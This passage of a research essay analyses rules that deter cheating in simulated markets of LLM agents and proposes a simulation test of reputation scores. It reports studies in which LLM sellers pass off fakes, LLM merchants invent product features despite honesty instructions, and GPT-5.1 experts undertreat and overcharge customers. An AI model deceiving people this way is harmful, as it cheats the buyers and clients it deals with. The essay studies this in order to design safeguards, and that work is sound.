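Ng and Shen's agents could turn down any trade, yet publishing a score brought them no visible benefit. A score can also fail when buyers can choose their sellers but keep buying from those with bad records. Even then, penalties, deposits and liability rules can make a seller lose money on the dishonest sale itself.

### Ratings that cost sellers no sales

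In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online shop in which ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Sellers chose what quality to make and what quality to advertise. The platform fixed a price for each advertised quality. Buyers saw each seller's thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, but learned a product's true quality only after paying.

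| Sale | Cost to make | Price | Value to buyer | Seller earns | Buyer earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High quality, honestly advertised | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Low quality, honestly advertised | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Low quality, advertised as high | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | −4 |

In every round, Lei and colleagues asked each seller how it would exploit weaknesses in the rating system. When asked to imagine that the market was about to close and delete their reputations, all sellers said they would sell low quality. In 43% of answers, sellers said they would sell low quality at the start of the market, when buyers could not see their history. In 63%, they said they would take a new identity to escape bad reviews.

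These figures come from leading questions with two options each, so they are poor estimates of how often sellers cheat. The question about a new identity described every seller as having many bad reviews because of past fraud, whether or not that was true. Sellers' actual conduct was more honest than their answers. In the runs with interviews, 26% of the products listed were low-quality goods advertised as high quality. In another set of runs with ratings alone, such products made up 13% of sales.

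Buyers bought every product on offer, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. Although buyers were free to decline, the market therefore worked much as if ratings were published with no penalty attached. Buyers had plenty of money and could expect to gain from buying. In the second set of runs, about 17.5% of the products advertised as high quality were fakes, so a buyer could expect to gain 2.6 from each purchase. A seller was worth avoiding only if more than half of the products it advertised as high quality were fakes. Buyers with less to spend would have had to choose between sellers, which might have made the ratings matter.

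Most sales were honest, although Lei and colleagues point out that a seller that cared only about profit should have cheated on every sale under these conditions. The sellers had been told in their instructions that a higher rating might attract more buyers, so some may have been protecting ratings that were worth nothing to them.

### Deposits on individual claims

In other runs, sellers could attach a warrant to a product, which is a deposit that the seller forfeits if a buyer proves its claim false. The seller's profit on a sale is then

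P − C − δE,

where P is the price for the advertised quality, C is the cost of the quality it actually made and E is the deposit. The value of δ is 1 if a buyer successfully challenges the claim and 0 otherwise.

The deposit on a high-quality claim was 8, and a challenge cost the buyer 1. Suppose a seller makes a low-quality product for 2 and sells it as high quality for 8, with a warrant. If the buyer does nothing, the seller earns 6. If the buyer challenges, the seller forfeits 8 and loses 2 overall. The buyer, who was down 4 after the purchase, receives 8 and pays 1, for a net gain of 3.

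If buyers challenge a share p of false claims, each false claim earns the seller 6 − 8p on average. When p is above one quarter, this is less than the 4 the seller would earn from an honest high-quality sale.

This threshold compares one sale with another, but fakes are cheaper to make, so a seller with a limited budget can make more of them. Each dollar spent on honest high-quality goods earns 1, while a dollar spent on fakes earns 3 − 4p. Unless deposits come out of the same budget, cheating earns more per dollar until buyers challenge half of all false claims.

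Cheated buyers have a strong incentive to file a challenge, because they pay 1 for the chance to win 8. A challenge is worthwhile if it has more than a 12.5% chance of succeeding, whereas a victim in Ng and Shen's market needed a 60% chance of winning to justify a complaint.

Warrants were optional, though, so a seller could still offer fakes without one. The deposit deters these sales only if buyers avoid products advertised as high quality without a warrant. If they do, cheats can't sell fakes without a warrant, and honest sellers have a reason to offer warrants, which cost them nothing when their claims are true. Buyers can follow this rule without studying anyone's history. In the simulation, however, every product sold, so a seller lost nothing by leaving the warrant off.

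Cheating still fell sharply. The table gives averages per run over five runs.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest high-quality sales | 216 | 365 |
| Honest low-quality sales | 95 | 83 |
| Low quality sold as high | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

The combined gains of buyers and sellers rose by 55%, mostly because sellers made more high-quality goods. Replacing 32 fakes with honest high-quality products would account for less than a fifth of the increase. With ratings alone, sellers spent only about 64% of their production budgets, even though everything they made sold at a profit. With warrants, they spent about 92%.

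The totals also imply that no seller lost a deposit, because sellers made exactly the profit they would have made if each honest sale earned its usual profit and each of the 14 fakes earned the full 6. Either the remaining fakes carried no warrant, buyers did not challenge them, or the published totals leave out forfeited deposits. If no deposits were forfeited, the risk of losing one may have been enough to deter sellers. But their instructions also explained in detail what a dishonest seller would lose, which may have influenced them more than the incentives themselves.

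The sellers' behavior changed easily in a further set of runs. Lei and colleagues posted a message to sellers about rising platform fees, a price war or a large loan payment due within a week, expecting this pressure to encourage cheating. The messages changed no prices or costs in the simulation. With ratings alone, there were 7 to 10 fakes per run, compared with 46 in the earlier runs and 14 in those with warrants. Something about the messages, or the channel that carried them, apparently made sellers more honest than warrants had.

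With warrants, the number of fakes fell to 0 after the message about fees and to 1 after the message about the loan, but only from 10 to 8 after the message about a price war. So warrants probably help, but the drop from 46 to 14 is not a reliable estimate of how much.

A deposit is still at risk in the last round, when a rating no longer matters. Sellers wrote more about deceiving buyers in the last three rounds with ratings alone, but not with warrants.

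### Buyer protection on eBay

Human sellers also seem to behave worse when they are about to leave. Lei and colleagues cite a 2010 study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu, in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site. This could be because sellers cheat once they no longer need their reputation. But some may have left because their business was already going badly, and given poor service without meaning to cheat.

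They also cite a 2016 study of eBay by Hui and colleagues as evidence that buyer protection, enforced from outside the trade, can improve welfare compared with reputation alone. Whether such protection deters sellers from selling fakes depends on who pays for it. Suppose a seller in the simulated shop has to refund the full price of a fake and the buyer keeps the product. The seller ends up with 8 − 2 − 8 = −2, the same as if it had forfeited the deposit. If the platform pays the refund instead, the buyer is just as well protected, but the seller keeps its 6.

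A refund can therefore deter defection as effectively as a deposit if the platform can collect it. The platform may be unable to collect from a seller that has closed its account and withdrawn its money. It could instead hold each payment until the buyer has had time to inspect the product, and take any refund from that money without requiring sellers to pay a deposit in advance.

### Liability for the result

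Some buyers cannot tell what they needed even after paying. A car owner, for example, may not know whether the replaced part was broken. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such a market in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, using four experts and four consumers, all running on GPT-5.1.

Each consumer is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the expert can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the consumer, who can instead stay out of the market and keep 1.6. Experts compete by setting a price for each treatment. They can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one, or giving the expensive treatment to a consumer with a small problem.

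Erlei and Meub tested two rules against these frauds. Under verifiability, consumers can check which treatment they received, so the expert has to charge the price for that treatment. Under liability, the expert has to solve the problem.

In single encounters with neither rule, experts told to maximise their own payoff and experts given no objective always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. Consumers avoided both groups.

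Under liability, every consumer took part and the treatment always worked. These experts charged about 8 on average whichever treatment they gave, which left the consumer with 2 and the expert with about 4, or two-thirds of the gains. The simulation enforced liability perfectly, because experts could not choose a treatment that would fail. In a real market, somebody would have to prove the failure and make the expert pay.

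Erlei and Meub tested reputation only in 16-round markets and did not test liability in those markets, so their results do not show what either adds to the other. Reputation was also private. Consumers could recognise experts and remember the outcomes of their own visits, but they could not see other consumers' experiences.

The table shows how often experts gave the cheap treatment for a big problem. The figures for people come from Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's 2011 experiment, which had almost the same rules.

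| Experts | Anonymous | Recognisable | Anonymous, verifiable treatment | Recognisable, verifiable treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, maximise own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |

Consumers knew when an expert had cheated them in this way, because an unsolved problem earned them nothing, but they went back anyway if the price was low enough. In the markets with no verifiability and experts instructed to maximise their own payoff, making experts recognisable reduced consumers' combined income over 16 rounds from 160 to 55, about half of the 102 they would have earned by staying out. When the single sentence stating that objective was left out of the experts' instructions, making them recognisable instead raised consumers' income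 from 103 to 184.

Telling experts to care only about fairness reduced this kind of fraud far more than verifiability or reputation did. But a market operator cannot rely on such instructions, because the traders' owners write them.

### Setting a penalty from complaints alone

Warrants and liability both require someone to find out what really happened. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty for a platform that sees only complaints.

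In their simulation, LLM merchants write product listings and can invent features, such as "fully waterproof". Instructions to be honest did little to stop them. Under competitive pressure, merchants given a standard honesty instruction still had fabrication rates of 63–80%, depending on the model. Letting buyers choose made matters worse, because LLM buyers who compared an honest listing with a dishonest one for the same product preferred the dishonest one at least 80% of the time.

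The penalty is a deduction from the merchant's reputation, r, which runs from 0 to 1 and recovers gradually over time. Each round the platform deducts

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the merchant's complaint rate, τ is the rate the platform tolerates and c sets the overall severity.

The tolerated rate, τ, protects honest merchants, who still receive complaints from mistaken buyers. If enough merchants are nearly honest, the platform can estimate how common these mistakes are from the lowest complaint rates in the market, then add a margin to set τ. For example, if 5% of honest merchants' buyers complain and the margin is half of that, τ is 7.5%, about the value used in the experiments. A merchant with a complaint rate of 5% then loses nothing.

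The term λ makes the deduction larger for trusted merchants. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check these merchants' claims less carefully, so the same lie leads to fewer complaints. With λ at 3.6, the deduction for a given excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large for a merchant with a perfect reputation as for one with a reputation of 0. The platform has to assume a value for λ or estimate it from audits, because it cannot tell from complaints how many buyers were misled without noticing.

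A merchant can avoid the penalty by keeping its rate of lying just below the tolerated rate. Yang and colleagues calculate that a merchant that did this perfectly would cause a consumer harm of 0.023 under their main assumptions, on a scale where 1 means that every buyer is misled. If only 30% of misled buyers complained, the harm would rise to 0.088. The method stops working when misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones. LLM merchants instructed to exploit the tolerance were much less precise. They lied too often, and their reputations collapsed.

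Honest merchants kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 96% under the Beta formula and 91% under a constant penalty with no tolerance. However, the penalty alone hardly changed how often merchants lied. They became more honest only when, after their score fell, they also received a short note telling them to reconsider whatever might have lowered it. If the note stayed in their memory, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

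Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants were protecting their sales, because a generic note sent at the same moments had almost no effect. But they did not send the real note at those moments to merchants whose reputation was safe. When a version of the real note appeared every round, merchants became more honest even if they lost nothing by lying, so part of the effect may come from the wording.

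A platform could send such a note as an account notice, but a merchant's owner could filter it out. Without the note, the penalty protects buyers mainly by shifting sales away from merchants with low ratings. Even this depends on the assumption, built into the simulation, that a lower rating reduces demand. The buyers in the simulated shop bought everything on offer, so they would have kept the dishonest merchants in business.

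### Penalties that other traders pay to impose

A market can do without a central judge by letting traders punish one another. The public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues shows why this can fail even when punishment is cheap. In groups with sanctions, an agent could spend 1 token to take 3 from another member or to give another member 1.

Suppose all seven agents join such a group and one of them keeps its 20 tokens instead of contributing. The game multiplies contributions by 1.6 and divides them equally, so the free rider ends up with 15.4 more tokens than if it had contributed everything. The other six could take 18 from it by spending one token each. If the free rider then started to contribute, each of the six would gain 4.6 in every later round. Punishing is worthwhile for the group, but each member would rather let the others pay for it.

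The other models shared DeepSeek-V3's preference for rewards. For every 100 rewards, GPT-4o agents imposed almost no punishments and Llama-3.3-70B agents imposed 6, while people imposed 166. A reward moves a token from one member to another, whereas a punishment destroys 4 tokens in total, so preferring rewards leaves the group with more tokens as long as everyone contributes even without punishment.

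The agents with a higher ratio of punishments to rewards were not more cooperative. The model o1-mini punished 60 times for every 100 rewards it gave, but it joined the group with sanctions only 28% of the time and contributed at most a quarter of its tokens in 69% of its decisions. This does not show that punishment fails, because the agents chose whether to join that group. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may punish differently.

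Group members may have a better reason to punish one another if outsiders judge them all together. In *Sustaining Group Reputation*, Kimbrough and Rubin (2015) had people play a trust game with randomly changing partners, in which each player knew only their partner's group. They varied whether information about members' transactions was shared and whether members of a group could punish one another.

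The mere threat of punishment within a group was enough to discourage bad behavior. Sharing information made a group's later gains from trade larger after good conduct and smaller after bad conduct. Information alone can therefore trap a group in a bad reputation, because outsiders who distrust it give its members few chances to show that they have improved.

When a company runs many LLM agents under one name and one of them cheats, buyers may stop trusting all of them. This gives the company a reason to find the offender and correct or remove it. The company can also read the agent's logs, which outsiders usually cannot. But the incentive only works if the company loses more from the damage to its name than it gains from the cheating, and if it cannot easily start again under a new name.

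### Who pays and what has to be proved

The rules differ in who bears the cost and in how much somebody has to establish before a cheat loses anything.

| Rule | Who bears the cost | What someone must establish | A likely way to fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warrant | The seller ties up a deposit, and the buyer pays to challenge | The product does not match the claim | Buyers accept claims without warrants |
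| Refund | The seller, or the platform if it cannot collect | The product does not match the claim | The seller leaves with the money |
| Liability | The expert pays for a treatment that works | The problem remains unsolved | Experts overcharge |
| Deduction from reputation | The seller loses rating | Complaints exceed the usual rate of mistakes | Buyers ignore ratings |
| Sanctions by other traders | The punisher and its target | Nothing, since the punisher decides | Everyone leaves it to others |
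| Punishment within a group | The group and the offender | Which member cheated | The group profits from the cheating |

Proof is rarely perfect, but some errors weaken a warrant less than others. If every cheated buyer in the simulated shop challenges but the judge recognises only 60% of false claims, cheating earns 6 − 8 × 0.6 = 1.2 per sale on average. An honest sale earns 4, so the deposit still makes honesty more profitable even though 40% of cheats go unpunished.

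Wrongly punishing honest sellers causes more trouble. If the judge upholds a share e of challenges to true claims, a buyer who challenges an honest sale gains 8e − 1 on average, so buyers profit from challenging every sale once e exceeds 1/8. An honest high-quality sale is then worth 4 − 8e, which falls from 3 at e = 1/8 to zero at e = 1/2.

A larger deposit can make up for cheats who escape, but it also makes wrongly upheld challenges more harmful. A fake earns 2 more than an honest high-quality product if nobody challenges it, so the deposit multiplied by the chance of losing it must exceed 2. If only one false claim in ten leads to a successful challenge, the deposit must be more than 20, or two and a half times the price. With a deposit of that size, buyers would profit from challenging honest sellers if the judge wrongly upheld more than one challenge in 20. The operator could discourage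 such challenges by raising the fee, but this would also deter buyers with genuine complaints.

Deposits work best for claims that software can check with few errors, such as whether a payment arrived or a file matches its description. For claims about the quality of advice, a judge may be wrong too often for large deposits to be fair. Lowering a seller's score only when complaints exceed a tolerated rate is safer for honest sellers, because a few mistaken complaints have no effect. However, the market then depends again on buyers acting on the score.

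## Testing whether a score deters defectors or only warns their partners

Before opening a market, an operator can simulate it with LLM agents to test whether traders act on the score and whether it changes how defectors behave. The operator has to switch the score and the possible responses to it on and off separately in the simulation.

### Eight versions of the market

The test has eight versions, one for each combination of three settings: whether partners see each other's scores, whether traders can decline a trade, and whether they can cut a link after a trade.

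| What traders can do | Score hidden | Score published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither refuse nor cut links | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse only | 3 | 4 |
| Cut links only | 5 | 6 |
| Refuse and cut links | 7 | 8 |

Version 2 only publishes the score and gives agents no way to refuse or leave. Ng and Shen ran something close to versions 3, 4 and 8, but neither they nor Ren and colleagues tested a score without those options.

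In versions 1, 2, 5 and 6, the software pairs traders, who choose only whether to deliver. It calculates scores in all eight versions, even when it hides them, so the operator can compare traders with the same record.

Each version needs two sets of runs, one with only LLM agents instructed to maximise their own earnings and one that adds a fixed number of hardcoded defectors. Separate runs matter because hardcoded defectors provoke retaliation, which could hide a fall in cheating among the agents that respond to incentives.

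The operator should also check that the payoff-seeking agents can be deterred. They should defect often in version 1, or there will be little defection for the score to reduce. Adding an automatic fine of 5 for each defection should stop them, since defecting gains only 1 in the barter market. If they keep defecting despite the fine, the operator cannot tell whether a score fails to deter them because it is weak or because they ignore incentives.

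### Three measures

The measure of deterrence is the payoff-seeking agents' defection rate, the share of their trades in which they fail to deliver. The main figure should include only trades with partners who have good scores. Otherwise an agent that punishes cheats would appear undeterred, and the agents tested by Tewolde and colleagues punished heavily. The operator should average the agents' individual rates rather than pool all trades, because a pooled rate would fall when defectors lost partners, even if they cheated in every remaining trade.

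The operator should also report the rate in each agent's first trade, which gave the best evidence of deterrence in the York experiment.

To measure protection, the operator can count the units that each LLM agent delivers to hardcoded defectors without getting anything back. An agent that refuses every trade loses nothing, so the operator also needs to report what the LLM agents earn from trading with each other.

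The third measure is the chance that a partner accepts an offer at each score or, where traders cannot refuse, the chance that the partner delivers. Partners may also treat a trader with a bad score differently because it offers worse terms or because they remember it defecting on them. To isolate the score's effect, the software can insert test offers with identical terms, an unfamiliar name and a randomly chosen score. In the barter market, if partners accept all offers at a good score, they must accept no more than about 58% at a bad one to meet the earlier threshold of 42% refusals.

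### Reading the results

The next table compares version 3 with several possible outcomes of version 4. All its figures are invented.

| Invented result | Payoff-seeking agents' defection rate | Units lost to hardcoded defectors, per honest agent | Offers accepted at a good score | Offers accepted at a bad score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score hidden (version 3) | 40% | 10 | 90% | 80% |
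| Published: deters and protects | 12% | 3 | 92% | 25% |
| Published: only protects | 39% | 3 | 91% | 25% |
| Published: nobody acts on it | 40% | 10 | 90% | 79% |
| Published: defectors change, partners do not | 14% | 10 | 90% | 78% |
| Published: partners refuse almost everyone | 38% | 3 | 40% | 25% |

If the score only warns partners, they refuse bad traders often enough to make cheating unprofitable, but the payoff-seeking agents cheat anyway. These agents may not foresee the refusals, or may care too little about later rounds. Making the score more accurate would not fix either problem. The operator could tell agents how much business they would lose with a bad score, or require a deposit that they lose as soon as they cheat.

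If publishing scores makes defectors cheat less but doesn't change how their partners act, the defectors are probably responding to the announcement that others will see their scores. This deters them, but the effect may not last, because an agent that tries cheating will find that a bad score has almost no consequences.

In the last row, losses fall because partners turn down most offers, including those from traders with good scores. Honest conduct attracts too little extra business to be worthwhile. An operator that looked only at losses would mistake this outcome for one in the second or third row.

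A second invented table gives the defection rate in all eight versions.

| What traders can do | Score hidden | Score published | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither refuse nor cut links | 60% | 57% | 3 points |
| Refuse only | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| Cut links only | 40% | 22% | 18 points |
| Refuse and cut links | 35% | 10% | 25 points |

The right to refuse and cut links produces half of the 50-point fall between version 1 and version 8, even with the score hidden. An operator who compared only those two versions might credit the whole fall to the score. In a market that assigns partners and doesn't let agents refuse or cut links, the operator should expect a fall of only 3 points.

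### How many runs to do

The number of runs depends on how much the results vary when the operator repeats the same version. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, gives a rule for comparing two groups:

runs per version = 16 × (s / d)²,

where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference the operator wants to detect. This gives 80% power at the 5% level. If the true difference is d, the test finds a significant difference about four times in five. If there is no difference, it reports one 5% of the time.

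The factor of 16 makes the true difference about 2.8 times the standard error of the measured difference. A measured difference is significant if it exceeds about 2 standard errors, and around 80% of measured differences will exceed that threshold. Each version needs 16 runs if the spread s equals the difference sought, 4 if the spread is half the difference, and 64 if it is twice the difference.

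The rule is too optimistic for small numbers of runs. Lehr calculates that when the rule gives 6 runs, the power is really 72%. With 4 runs the power is only about 65%, and a fifth run raises it to about 79%.

An operator has to estimate s from a pilot, and three runs are too few. The margins that Tewolde and colleagues report for their three repetitions appear to be standard errors. If so, s for the overall cooperation rate in their prisoner's dilemma with first-order records was between 2 and 11 percentage points, depending on the setting. To detect a change of 10 points, an operator would need one run if s is 2 points and about 20 if it is 11. Ten pilot runs give a much better estimate, although the true value of s could still be nearly twice the estimate.

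Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, does not remove the need for repeated runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. Success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs of the same agent, and still varied at temperature 0. Two attempts at a task often diverged within the first few per cent of the text and then followed different strategies.

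Trades within a run influence one another, so each run counts as one result, however many trades it contains. Ye and colleagues count their runs this way.

Lehr's rule also gives the size of difference that a given number of runs can detect. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), a simulated labour market, mostly uses 10 runs per condition, and 5 for its robustness checks. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) uses 30 runs of a simulated online forum. For the test to have roughly 80% power, a difference has to be about 1.8 times the spread with 5 runs, 1.3 times with 10, and 0.7 times with 30.

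Testing every possible comparison would require many more runs. Eight versions form 28 pairs, so three measures give 84 comparisons, and about four would look significant by chance if nothing had any effect. Correcting for this makes real differences harder to detect. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) compared three methods of governing a group of agents, with five runs of each. On four measures, every run under one method scored higher than every run under another. This is the clearest result five runs can give, but the differences were no longer significant after a correction for 15 comparisons.

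The operator should therefore choose a few comparisons in advance. The four rows of the second invented table are natural choices, since each compares defection with the score hidden and with it published. Dividing the 5% significance level among the four leaves 1.25% for each. At the slightly stricter 1% level, Lehr's multiplier is 23.5 instead of 16, so about 24 runs per version would be enough when the spread equals the difference sought. With eight versions and two sets of runs, the test needs 384 runs. An operator that will assign partners regardless of the result needs only versions 1 and 2, or 96 runs.

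A test of whether the score reduces defection more when traders can respond to it compares two falls in defection, such as the 3 points and the 25 points above. The difference between two falls is noisier than either fall alone, so the multiplier doubles to 32 at the 5% level.

A non-significant result does not prove that the score has no effect. With 16 runs per version and a spread equal to d, the 95% margin of error is about 0.7d. A measured difference of zero would rule out an effect as large as d, but not an effect half that size.

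### What to hold constant and what to vary

Several other features of the simulation can produce the same patterns as a good or bad score.

| Feature | What to do | False conclusion if the operator ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private memory of partners | Run the test with and without it | Scores are useless, when agents already remember who cheated them |
| Messages | Switch them off for the main test, then repeat it with them on | Scores add nothing, when victims' warnings spread the same information |
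| Knowledge of the last round | Tell agents in every version the same continuation probability, and no final round | Scores cannot deter, when agents near the end have nothing to lose |
| Newcomers' starting score | Try a high and a low one | Scores do not protect, when every new defector arrives with a perfect one |
| Prompt wording | Use several wordings, each equally often in every version | Scores deter, when a sentence about reputation made agents more careful |
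| Model | Repeat the test with several models, alone and mixed | LLM agents respond to scores, when only one model does |

Private memory matters most in small markets. Ng and Shen's agents began with seven to nine neighbours and had up to 200 rounds to learn how they behaved. An operator expecting thousands of traders should make repeat meetings as rare in the simulation as they will be in the real market, or it will underestimate what a public score adds.

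Agents who aren't told when trading ends must guess how much future business they stand to lose. Ng and Shen's prompt, for example, gave the current round number but not the final one. If agents' guesses differ between versions, the operator could mistake the effect of those guesses for an effect of the score.

Publishing a score requires changing the prompt, so the wording is hard to hold constant. If the operator tells agents that future partners will see their actions, as Tewolde and colleagues did in their experiments, a fair comparison requires telling agents in the hidden-score version just as plainly that partners will not. The operator can also test the announcement and the display of scores separately. In one extra version, agents are told that partners will see their scores, but the software never displays any. In another, agents see their partners' scores but aren't told that anyone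 sees theirs. A fall in defection in the first would come from the announcement, and a fall in losses in the second would come from agents being warned about their partners.

Ye and colleagues distinguish changes to the design of a simulation, such as its network, from changes to how the prompt presents the same design. They argue that researchers often overlook changes in presentation, and that simulations used to choose policies need the most thorough checks. The way a prompt displays a score could affect the results, so the operator should test it as a number, a list of past trades and a sentence.

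Software errors can also look like defection. The agents in *The Energy Society* made about three errors per run, or roughly 0.6 per agent. If an agent tries to deliver but writes the command incorrectly, the software should log an error and leave the agent's score unchanged. Otherwise a less capable model will appear less honest, and partners will punish it for mistakes.

The test should also include the largest trades the market will allow. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained simpler agents by trial and error. In one version reputation affected the agents' rewards, and in another they could only observe it. Cooperation was similar in both versions when the temptation to defect was weak, but as the temptation grew, the agents that could only observe reputation cooperated less than the others. These were not LLM agents, but a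 score tested only on small trades could fail in the same way on large ones.
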